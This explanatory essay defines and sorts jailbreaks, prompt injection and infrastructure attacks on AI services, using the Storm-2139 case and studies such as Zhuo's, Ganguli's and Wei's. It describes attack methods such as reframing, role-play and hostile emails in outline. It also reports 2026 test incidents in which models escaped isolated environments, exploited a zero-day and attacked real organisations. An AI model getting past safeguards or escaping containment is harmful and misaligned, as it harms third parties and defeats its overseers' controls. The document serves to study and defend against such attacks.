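In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive stages of an attack. In computer security, a kill chain is a list of the stages an attack passes through, which helps defenders find places to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injections have grown into something like malware, which they call "promptware", and they divide it into seven stages. The first, prompt injection, gives the attacker access, and the second, jailbreaking, gives the attacker more power. The other five are familiar from ordinary hacking: exploring the system, keeping access to it, receiving further commands, spreading, and carrying out the attacker's goal.

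Suppose the shop's assistant can read incoming email and look up orders. A hostile email completes the first stage of the attack by reaching the model. If the email asks for other customers' addresses, which the model would normally refuse to reveal, its text must also overcome that refusal. Brodt and colleagues compare this second stage to "privilege escalation", in which an intruder with an ordinary computer account gains an administrator's powers. Here the term means getting the model to use abilities that it has but withholds, since a language model has no such accounts. MITRE likewise lists privilege escalation among the reasons for jailbreaking a model, for instance to make it use its tools.

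This differs from PIAtlas on what counts as an injection. Brodt and colleagues consider the injection complete once the hostile text is in front of the model, whether or not the model obeys it, while Damianakis and Psounis define the injection as the model's obedience. They would agree about what happened when the chatbot follows the rival's review against the shop's orders, but Damianakis and Psounis call the obedience an injection, and Brodt and colleagues would call it a jailbreak delivered by an injection.

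The staged view helps anyone defending an assistant that reads outside material, because it shows that keeping hostile text out is only one of several ways to stop an attack. The shop could, for example, let its assistant see only the orders of the customer it is talking to. The stages fit an ordinary chatbot less well, because a user typing into a chat window already has access to the model and completes the first stage just by sending a message. An attack can also skip the second stage, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge, if the hostile text asks for something the model would do for anyone. So although a jailbreak can serve as the second stage of an attack, that is a poor way to define one.

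### Is breaking a business rule a jailbreak?

If a customer talks a shop's chatbot into promising half off a sofa, although the system prompt forbids discounts, this is not a jailbreak by Damianakis and Psounis's definition. They say that forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor, or getting a translation tool to write code, breaks "only the application's rules", and they classify both as injections. The sofa case is not a jailbreak by Willison's definition either, since the customer has not subverted a safety filter built into the model.

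A practical reason for this view is that a developer who counts jailbreaks usually wants to know whether the model will still refuse to help with a weapon, and the discounted sofa doesn't show whether it will. If every broken business rule counted, the developer's total would also depend partly on how carefully its customers write their system prompts.

Brodt and colleagues, by contrast, say a jailbreak can bypass either the refusals a model learned in training or the restrictions in an application's system prompt. Microsoft's and NIST's definitions support this view, as do the maths experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, in which known jailbreak methods worked against restrictions set only by a system prompt.

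Another problem with the "no" answer is that business rules are often safety rules too. An operator that forbids its children's homework tutor from discussing crash diets is making a product decision and also protecting the children. Platforms also put safety instructions in the system prompt, as Anthropic does when it detects a possible attempt to produce malware. If only trained refusals count, then whether getting past a rule about malware is a jailbreak depends on whether the rule came from training or from the system prompt, which seems arbitrary.

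Getting a shop's model to break the shop's discount rule is better counted as a jailbreak, provided that whoever reports it also says whose rule was broken. "A jailbreak of the shop's discount rule" won't alarm anyone who is worried about weapons. The same event is also a direct prompt injection, because the customer's text overrode the shop's instructions, so it is fine to use both terms. When a third party planted the text, "injection" is more informative for the shop, because the customer who received the odd reply did nothing to cause it.

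The shop, unlike the developer, can take the decision away from the model by making the checkout program accept only discounts on the official price list. The chatbot might still promise half off, and the shop might have an annoyed customer, but the promise would not change the price at checkout.

### Attacks on the host

**Stolen credentials.** Programs send requests to a rented model through an interface called an API. Each program identifies itself with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the platform bills the key's account. Someone who gets hold of the shop's key can use the model at the shop's expense, and if the platform notices abuse, it closes the shop's account.

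The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, as reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). One seller offered an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API keys. The seller claimed that the tool had produced 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

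A stolen key cannot by itself bypass the provider's safety training, although Pogorelec writes that the arrangement does so. The thief's requests go to the same model as anyone else's, with the same training and usually the same classifiers. The key lets the thief avoid the bill and the account checks. If the model also helps with an attack that it should refuse, either somebody has jailbroken it or the request looked legitimate. The latter is quite possible in security work, where defenders and attackers run many of the same scans.

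**Resold access.** Some people sell access to a model without the platform's permission. The buyer never opens an account, so the platform sees only the reseller or the victim whose key the reseller is using. Pogorelec reports that one reseller charged $0.053 per million input tokens for a GLM model, about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Such a low price is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, because GLM models are open-weight and a reseller can run them on its own machines.

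In November 2026 the UK's NCSC mentioned this trade in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks that use AI agents. It had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the three officials who wrote the warning attributed the attacks' new speed and persistence to automated attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

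The officials mentioned resellers only in those few words and gave no figure for how many attackers use them. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that they wrote that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen. But they warned that an agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Keys to AI models are presumably as easy to find as any others.

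Open models and resold access to commercial models both let an attacker avoid the developer's account checks. Resold access usually leaves the refusal training and classifiers in place, so the buyer may still need a jailbreak, whereas an attacker with an open model can remove the refusals altogether. Pogorelec reports that discussion of jailbreaking on the forums grew by roughly three quarters during the study and remained the most popular topic, but that skilled members were turning to open-weight models. These are counts of conversations, which may not match what people did.

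Serving software receives customers' requests, runs the model and sends back replies. A flaw in it could let a stranger use the model without an account or read other people's conversations. Attackers don't need a flaw if the owner has left a server open to the internet. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

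Criminals' own services have the same problem. Pogorelec mentions a chatbot sold to criminals that was breached in 2026. The attacker did not need to change the chatbot's output to expose the emails, payment data and subscription details of roughly 19,000 users.

**Theft of weights.** Stealing a closed model's weights is an infrastructure attack, even if nobody has yet prompted the model. The thief can then run the model without the developer's classifiers and account checks, much like someone who downloads an open-weight model. A jailbreak gets one reply or one conversation at a time, and the developer can respond by improving the safeguards. After a theft, those improvements protect only the developer's own copy. The developer can replace a stolen key or repair a server, but it cannot recall a copied file.

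### Storm-2139

A real case can fall into more than one category. In late July 2024 Microsoft found that someone was using customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI service to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The keys had been exposed on public websites. That December the company sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

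Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles in the group, which it calls Storm-2139. "Creators" built tools for abusing AI services. "Providers" adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. "Users" made the forbidden content, much of it sexual images of celebrities. The group allegedly used the exposed keys to enter accounts, changed what the services would do, and resold the access with detailed instructions for making the content.

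The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members began speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and some blamed one another. Others posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers, saying that somebody else was responsible. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them because doing so might interfere with a criminal investigation.

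This account comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff, which also had reason to emphasise how effective its lawsuit was. Quarrels in a chat channel are modest evidence that the suit would deter anyone else. But the account shows why a single label is not enough. Replacing the stolen keys would have left the method for getting past the safeguards intact, and better safeguards would not have stopped strangers from running up customers' bills.

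### When models attacked real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 looked like jailbreaks from the outside. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports that the models exploited a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

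Anthropic then went through its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking ability and entered the systems of three real organisations. Horne adds that one model uploaded malware, which ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some of the tests with internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, turned up in August. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. One outside partner built the environments for all four tests. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to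 the real internet. Anthropic has also agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

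Google's and Meta's models also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of the cases at the four companies, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Some of the models therefore misused outside organisations' credentials, much as key thieves misuse those of AI companies' customers.

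### A sorting test

Three questions help to sort such cases.

1. What failed?
2. Who can repair it?
3. Would the same input work through a legitimate account?

To see why the third question matters, suppose a thief uses the shop's stolen key to get malware from the model. If any paying customer could get the same malware with the same words, replacing the key will lock out this thief but leave the weakness for others to exploit. If the words would fail from an ordinary account, the stolen account must have made the difference. It may have belonged to a security firm for which the platform had relaxed its safeguards, in which case the platform needs to protect such accounts better. The question is useful only for requests that a restriction should have stopped. If the thief asks for a poem, the model will write one, as it would for any customer, and that reveals nothing about its safeguards.

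| Case | What failed? | Who can repair it? | Would the same input work through a legitimate account? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the shop's chatbot into writing malware | The model's refusals, and any classifier meant to catch the reply | Mainly the developer and the platform | Yes; the customer used the chatbot in the normal way | Jailbreak |
| A rival's planted review makes the chatbot recommend the rival's sofa | The ordering of trusted and untrusted text | The shop, with help from the developer | Yes; an honest customer was using the chatbot | Prompt injection |
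| Storm-2139 | Customers' keys and Microsoft's safeguards | Customers and Microsoft | Uncertain | Infrastructure attack combined with a jailbreak |
| Claude enters real systems during Anthropic's tests | The isolation of the test network, and the model's judgement | The evaluation partner and Anthropic | The testers already had legitimate access | None of the three |

The developer and the shop share responsibility for preventing attacks like the planted review. The developer can train models to give less weight to instructions in reviews, but the shop decides whether the chatbot reads reviews and what it can do after reading them. Shared responsibility is common with prompt injection, and it gives each side an excuse to wait for the other to act.

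Microsoft said that Storm-2139 "altered the capabilities" of the services, which leaves it unclear how the group's tools worked. If the tools only changed the text of requests, any customer could have used them, and the safeguards were weak for everybody. If they depended on settings that came with the stolen accounts, the remedy was mostly better account security. Microsoft did not publish enough detail to settle this, probably because the detail would have helped imitators.

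The tests at Anthropic were not jailbreaks, because nobody got the models past a safeguard. The testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that protect the released models to find out how well the models could hack. They then asked for an attack on a target that they believed was simulated but was in fact real, and the model attacked it.

The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation, which was untrue, but they believed it. The test therefore lacks the intent that NIST requires, even though people who jailbreak models also tell them untrue things.

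Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These two faults are arguably more worrying than a jailbreak, because no attacker had to bring them out. They also call for different work, since repairing the test network would not make a model less willing to do harm, and stronger defences against hostile prompts would not have helped when the prompts came from Anthropic's own testing.

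OpenAI's incident differs from the others because its models did defeat a barrier. It was a jailbreak in the old Unix sense, since a program confined to one part of a system got out, but not in the sense people use for language models, because no user had prompted the models to break their rules. Under the sorting test, it was an infrastructure attack in which the models themselves attacked the software meant to contain them.

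## The 2023 study of ChatGPT by Zhuo and colleagues

On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, users shared ways to get past its refusals. Their posts showed that the refusals could fail but gave little idea how often, because people seldom post failed attempts. Two months later, in *Exploring AI Ethics of ChatGPT*, Zhuo, Huang and colleagues (2023) reported giving ChatGPT 100 unsafe requests, of which it answered two. They then reframed the other 98, and 95 of those attempts succeeded.

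OpenAI replaced that version of ChatGPT long ago, so the figures don't describe any current model. The study is still worth examining because it is small enough for a reader to check the arithmetic and see which conclusions the numbers can support.

### An experiment that began with tweets

The study is an experiment, though people often describe it as a literature survey. Zhuo and colleagues sent prompts to one system and judged the replies. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed 104 papers on red teaming and related kinds of testing. They classify the ChatGPT study as a "brute-force" test, their term for work in which people examine a model's inputs and outputs by hand, and do not include it among the earlier surveys they discuss separately.

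The paper's later title, *Red Teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking*, may also mislead readers into thinking that every result came from a jailbreak. Some of the results concern hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and these can occur when nobody is trying to get past a restriction. The February 2023 version had the subtitle "A Diagnostic Analysis", and its abstract mentioned neither jailbreaking nor red teaming.

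The tweets came first. Zhuo and colleagues sorted 305,701 of them into four themes:

- **Bias:** whether the model treats groups of people unfairly.
- **Robustness:** whether it holds up when someone alters or manipulates the input.
- **Reliability:** whether what it states is true.
- **Toxicity:** whether it produces insulting or hateful text.

Starting with tweets was sensible because ChatGPT was so new that nobody had a settled list of its faults. But tweets are poor evidence of how common a fault is. Users are probably more likely to post a shocking reply than a dull one, and they don't complain about false answers they believe. The tweets could suggest what to test, but measuring how often ChatGPT failed required experiments.

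Zhuo and colleagues first ran ChatGPT on samples from existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. They concluded that these benchmarks could not address many of the ethical risks, and they added case studies with their own prompts, including the test with 100 unsafe requests.

All of these results come from the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that this version was "less likely to refuse to answer questions". OpenAI presumably meant harmless questions that the launch version had refused, since the new version still refused nearly all the unsafe requests when Zhuo and colleagues asked plainly.

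OpenAI had already said in its launch announcement that ChatGPT would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions". It was also using a moderation tool to warn about or block some unsafe content, and it expected the tool to miss some of that content and to flag some that was harmless. The new finding in January 2023 was that, on this set of requests, ChatGPT's refusals failed almost every time once somebody changed the framing.

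### From 2 answers to 95

Zhuo and colleagues tested ChatGPT in two rounds. In the first, they made each of 100 requests directly, which showed whether there was a refusal to bypass. ChatGPT answered two of the requests, and the researchers dropped those, as Xu and colleagues' formula would require. In the second round, they reframed the remaining 98 requests and submitted them again.

The success rate for the second round is a single division:

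```
95 / 98 = 0.969, or 96.9%
```

The choice of denominator makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot in other studies. Reframing produced answers to 95% of the 100 requests, and ChatGPT answered 97% across the two rounds. If ChatGPT had answered 50 requests in the first round and 25 of the remaining 50 in the second, reframing would have produced answers to 50% of the remaining requests but only 25% of all requests, and ChatGPT would have answered 75% across the two rounds.

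Both rounds used the same requests, so the second set cannot have been milder than the first. Models do not refuse consistently, but chance would explain only a few of the additional answers. ChatGPT had answered only 2% of the plain requests, and at that rate, asking the other 98 plainly a second time would have produced about two more answers. That leaves more than 90 that need another explanation.

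A success rate from a small test also comes with some statistical uncertainty. A common way to express it for a percentage near 0 or 100 is the Wilson interval. Write `p` for the observed share, `n` for the number of attempts and `z` for 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95% confidence:

```
centre     = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
half-width = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

With `p` = 95/98 and `n` = 98, the centre is 0.952 and the half-width is 0.038, so the interval runs from about 91% to 99%. The simpler formula that most introductory courses teach would put the upper end slightly above 100%, which is impossible.

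The interval is narrow, but it has little relevance here because it treats the 98 requests as a random sample from some larger collection and estimates the success rate for that collection. Two of the paper's authors wrote the requests, and no list exists of all the unsafe things a person might ask from which they could have drawn a sample. Other researchers might have written requests that ChatGPT refused more often.

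People who write their own tests can also favour easy targets without meaning to. Feffer and colleagues describe a time-limited red-teaming exercise in which some testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. There is no evidence that Zhuo and colleagues did this. But if several of their requests were similar, a framing that worked for one would probably have worked for the others, and the 98 attempts would provide less information than 98 unrelated ones. The interval does not account for any such similarity either.

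It is therefore safer to read 96.9% as the rate for these particular requests. We cannot tell from the study whether the rate for "unsafe requests in general" was 70% or 99%, and it is doubtful that such a rate exists.

### Good benchmark scores, bad case studies

Several of the other results also changed sharply with the way the researchers tested. The table gives the main ones.

| What Zhuo and colleagues counted | First condition | Second condition |
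|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests that succeeded | 2 of 100, asked plainly | 95 of 98, after reframing |
| Toxic replies, as a fraction | 0.005, on a benchmark | 0.977 (42 of 43), when ChatGPT played a persona |
| Programs with biased code | 87%, at first | 31%, after a request to correct the bias |
| Answers with hallucinations | 24 of 100 | None |

The toxicity figures differ the most. ChatGPT's toxic fraction on the benchmark was 0.005, or one toxic reply in 200, which on its own would suggest that it very rarely produced toxic text. When Zhuo and colleagues had it speak as a persona, 42 of 43 replies were toxic. At the benchmark rate, there would have been about a four in five chance that none of the 43 would be toxic.

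Both figures can be right because the benchmark gives some idea of how ChatGPT behaves when nobody is trying to make it misbehave, while the persona test gives some idea of how it behaves when someone is. A company that quoted only the 0.005 would hide how easily its model could be made to produce toxic replies, but telling the public that 98% of ChatGPT's replies were toxic would be just as wrong. Anyone who cites either number should say which condition it came from.

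The biased code is a different sort of failure. Code can be biased if, for example, it scores people by their race or sex when neither is relevant to the task. Zhuo and colleagues found bias in 87% of the programs that ChatGPT wrote for this test, and in 31% after they asked it to correct the problem. The drop suggests that ChatGPT could often write a fairer program but didn't until it was asked. However, a user has to notice the bias before asking for a correction, and asking did not always remove it.

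In the reliability test, 24 of 100 answers contained hallucinations. The Wilson interval is about 17% to 33%, with the same doubt about how well the questions represent a wider set. The researchers did not have to overcome any resistance to get these answers, so they were not jailbreaks, and a user who received one might not have known anything was wrong.

Of the paper's findings, the gap between benchmarks and case studies has perhaps the best support from other research. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies on their own models. In every one, the red team brought out harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The companies had already evaluated all of these models in other ways, so a lack of benchmarks does not explain the missed behaviour. A person can follow up on an odd reply, and so can find failures that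 a fixed set of test items misses because its makers did not think of them.

That freedom also makes hand-made tests hard to compare. If a later model had scored 60% on someone else's hand-made requests, the difference from 96.9% could have come from the model, the requests, the framing or the judges. Benchmarks are meant to keep the requests, framing and judging the same across models.

### The same people wrote the test and marked it

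The two authors who wrote the unsafe requests also judged ChatGPT's answers. They agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1.00. Kappa is a measure of how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Kappa corrects for chance because judges can agree often without paying attention. If two people each marked 95 of the 98 reframed attempts as successes but picked them at random, they would still agree about 94% of the time, because nearly every attempt would be marked a success. When one outcome is rare, even one disagreement lowers kappa sharply. If the judges had differed on one of the 98 attempts, kappa would have fallen to about 0.80. A score of 1.00 therefore means that they also agreed on which few attempts failed.

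But a high kappa shows that the judging was consistent, not that it matched the true criteria for success, in the terms that Chouldechova and colleagues use. The two judges had written the requests together and presumably had the same idea of what counted as a successful answer. If they were too generous, they were probably too generous in the same way, which kappa cannot detect. They also knew which answers would make the paper more striking. An outside judge, working from written criteria and without knowing which framing had produced which answer, would have been a better check.

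Zhuo and colleagues also describe the reframing inconsistently, which makes the main result harder to interpret. The paper doesn't make clear whether one change of wording produced all 95 successes or each request needed its own. If one change was enough, they had found a single weakness, and OpenAI might have removed most of it with one fix. Otherwise, the success rate partly measures how patient and inventive the researchers were.

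The paper also uses its terms loosely, treating "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as interchangeable. The 95 successes are jailbreaks on most definitions, because the researchers typed the unsafe requests themselves and overcame ChatGPT's refusal. These results don't show whether a hostile web page or email could take over an assistant.

A larger gap is that the study counted any answer to an unsafe request as a success and didn't score how useful it was. Some of the 95 answers may have been inaccurate, since 24% of ChatGPT's answers in the paper's reliability test contained something false. That test used different questions, so its rate can't be applied to the 95 answers, and the number of useless ones among them is unknown.

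Zhuo and colleagues also didn't score severity, so a nasty joke and a set of dangerous instructions would each have counted as one success. Feffer and colleagues make a related point about asking how to build a bomb, a question many red teams use. Researchers ask it because developers say their models should refuse it, although some of the information is in encyclopedias and popular novels. An answer shows that the safeguard is brittle, but not necessarily that researchers find the answer itself alarming. The same caution applies to the 95 successes.

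Feffer and colleagues also list the study under "dissentive" risks, meaning risks whose definition or seriousness people disagree about. Of their 104 papers, 69 fall into that group alone. They think this emphasis draws attention from harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as revealing private information. The label suits the persona test, since people disagree about which jokes and insults are toxic, but it suits the hallucinations less well because whether a statement is false doesn't depend on the reader's values.

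The central comparison holds despite these serious faults. Even if the two judges were so lenient that half of the 95 successes should not count, ChatGPT would still have answered about 48 of the 98 requests it had refused when asked plainly. No plausible degree of leniency would bring the figure down to 2%. The study showed that this version of ChatGPT's refusals depended heavily on how a request was phrased and that a direct request was a poor test of them, though it did not establish how much danger this created.

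### What happened afterwards

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment under the same conditions for long, because OpenAI updated the model on 9 January 2023 and again on 30 January, the day the study first appeared. OpenAI's note on the second update mentioned only better factuality and mathematics. When The Decoder added the news to its earlier report, *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022), it said that no further information was available. Outsiders therefore could not know whether the refusals had changed too.

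By the time Zhuo and colleagues posted their final version on 29 May, OpenAI had given paying subscribers GPT-4 and had announced that new messages would no longer go to its "Legacy" GPT-3.5 model. Feffer and colleagues have since drawn up a list of questions for red teams to answer before, during and after a test. One of the first is which version of the model the team is evaluating. Zhuo and colleagues did well here, since their readers can at least tell what the figures refer to. Another is whether someone else could reproduce the activity. Nobody can reproduce Zhuo and colleagues' test, because the reframing is unclear and the model is no longer available.

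Such results can go out of date quickly. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, a follow-up from November 2023, reports that a bypass from an earlier paper no longer worked. ChatGPT now recognised the disguised request as potentially toxic, probably because of an update after that paper came out. A test of the old method alone would have suggested that the problem was solved, but newer prompts from the internet did work, and ChatGPT gave toxic replies even to harmless questions.

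Zhuo and colleagues argued that jailbreaks were unlikely to harm ordinary users, because writing such a prompt takes some effort and OpenAI could easily spot the prompts and patch them. Feffer and colleagues were less confident a few months later. They found that developers had said little in public about the many papers on jailbreaking, and that most of the weaknesses researchers had reported were still there. Both accounts can be true if a company can block a known prompt much more easily than it can remove the weakness that the prompt exploited.

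Later work has used the study mainly as an early example of manual testing. Feffer and colleagues list it in their survey as one of 15 papers that combine manual testing with disputed kinds of harm. They cite its classification but don't rely on the 96.9% figure, which seems right because the figure comes from two authors and one model that is no longer available.

The study left open whether a jailbroken model's answers are useful. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested this with 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked safeguards in real use, and found that the most advanced models still perform well after their restrictions fail. In 2022, a user who got past ChatGPT's refusals might have received a confident but wrong answer. Such errors gave some accidental protection, which has weakened as models have improved.

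## Other red-teaming studies and what they found

Zhuo and colleagues had two people write requests for one chatbot. Other researchers have hired hundreds of attackers, collected prompts from the internet, or had one model attack another. Companies have since replaced the models in the studies from 2022 to 2024, so those success rates don't describe current models. The patterns and explanations in those studies may have lasted longer, and researchers can check some of them against tests from 2025 and 2026.

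### Hired attackers and an automated one

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) examines whether language models become easier or harder to provoke as they get larger, and which safety measures help. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, then at the end rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The workers made 38,961 attacks without knowing which model they were talking to.

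The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters (another word for weights), and in four versions:

- a plain model, with one sample conversation to show it the format;
- a model with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which a scoring program passed on the two least harmful;
- a model that had learned, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to write replies that the scoring program rated highly.

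The scoring program was a model trained on the workers' choices between pairs of replies. By its scores, the RLHF models became harder to provoke as they got bigger, while the other three versions showed no trend. This was the paper's main result, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. Ganguli and colleagues had trained the RLHF models on the same scores they then used to grade them, and they acknowledge in a footnote that they expected those models to do well on this measure by design. The main result is therefore weak evidence that size made the models safer.

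The 14 sample conversations made no difference either, although they had seemed to reduce toxic replies in the same company's earlier tests with fixed prompts. Zhuo and colleagues later found a similar gap between results on benchmarks and results under live attack.

Raters also disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 transcripts, and the agreement among them and the original attacker was only 0.32 on a version of kappa for more than two judges. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to yes or no. The two judges in the ChatGPT study agreed perfectly, but Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Ganguli and colleagues listed what counts as a successful attempt among their open questions. Researchers were still working on that question in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) appeared.

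The search was also less thorough than the number of attacks suggests. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of them. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused one template over and over. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Anthropic's staff found in informal tests that role-play attacks worked on the RLHF model. The dataset of nearly 39,000 attempts has no attacks of this type, which became the most famous family of jailbreaks a few months later.

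One way to get more variety is to have a language model write the questions instead of people. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model to write questions for a chatbot that ran on the same model. A smaller model then marked each reply as offensive or not. Before any special training, the question-writer produced 500,000 questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive replies.

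The researchers then trained the question-writer to provoke more of them. Left alone, such training tends to settle on a single question that works, so they added a penalty for drifting from the model's original way of writing:

```
loss = α × drift + (1 − α) × attack loss
```

Training minimizes the loss. The attack loss falls as the questions draw more offensive replies, and `α` sets how much weight variety gets relative to success. With `α` at 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those paid human attackers had written for an earlier project. With `α` at 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the question-writing model kept exploiting one weakness.

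The chatbot was the same throughout, so 3.7% and 40% are its failure rates under particular methods of attack, not a general failure rate. The results also depend on the marking model, which could miss offensive replies or flag harmless ones.

Jailbreaking has since come to mean overcoming a model's refusal, and most of this work did not involve that. A chatbot that answers an innocent question with an insult was not refusing anything, and the plain models in Anthropic's study had no refusal training to overcome. The two projects contributed the method, including the idea of collecting attacks in bulk and using them to train safer models.

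### Two explanations for the failures

After ChatGPT's release, few of the many people who could show that refusals failed could explain why. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use.

They call the first **competing objectives**. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals sometimes conflict. The maths tutor from the earlier example has learned both to do what pupils ask and to withhold answers. Giving a hint usually satisfies both goals, but if a pupil's message makes them incompatible, the tutor may reveal the answer.

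The other explanation is **mismatched generalisation**. A model learns its abilities from an enormous range of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. Suppose the tutor picked up Welsh from its general training, but all its refusal training was in English. It may understand a sum in Welsh and still not refuse to do it.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including some controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They started with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming material, so the developers could already have trained against them. The researchers labelled the replies by hand and counted an on-topic answer as a success without checking its quality.

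| Share of the 32 requests that the model answered | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| A popular role-play prompt from a sharing website | 75% | 0% |
| The strongest single method for that model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods worked | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the least informative because it counts a success if any of the 28 methods worked. Even if 28 unrelated methods each had only a 10% chance of working, at least one would work about 95% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁸). But the strongest single methods came close to 100%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on combining them. It also held for 317 new requests written by GPT-4, which the researchers did not look at until they had collected the data. The best single method succeeded on 93% of these against GPT-4 and 89% against Claude.

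Wei and colleagues tested the competing-objectives explanation by comparing attacks with and without the feature that was supposed to create the conflict. Without it, one attack on GPT-4 fell from about 7 successes in 32 to 2, and another fell from 8 to none. The numbers are small, but both drops fit the explanation. For mismatched generalisation, they compared models of different ability. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable to requests in one unusual format. It could read them and answered about a third, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read them and so gave no useful answer.

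Claude has a zero in the role-play row because it refused every attack of that kind. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role play. But it also refused a harmless request in the same style, and it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Training against well-known prompts had made the model somewhat less useful without solving the general problem.

Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data will not solve the problem, because the conflict is in the training objective itself. The method OpenAI used for GPT-4's predecessors rewarded preferred replies but also penalised the model for moving too far from what it had learned before, so even safety training had to balance safety against other objectives. They also concluded that safeguards must be about as sophisticated as the model, which they call "safety-capability parity", since a filter that cannot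 process Welsh, for example, will not catch a harmful answer in Welsh.

The researchers could not see either company's training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The two explanations are also so broad that almost any successful jailbreak will fit one of them after the fact, so they are more useful as a guide to where safety training is likely to be weak than as a testable theory.

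### The prompts people shared

Most people who jailbroke ChatGPT in 2023 copied prompts from the internet. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. It identified 1,405 of them as jailbreak prompts, mainly from the labels users had given them.

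The "131 jailbreak communities" mentioned in the abstract are groups of similar prompts, not groups of people. A program compared the prompts in pairs, counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, and then grouped those that were close enough. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. The eleven biggest were mostly variations on a few well-known originals.

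Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79% did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites, where visitors could find them without joining a forum.

To see how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the eleven largest groups and combined them with questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted:

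```
13 topics × 30 questions × 55 prompts × 5 repeats = 107,250
```

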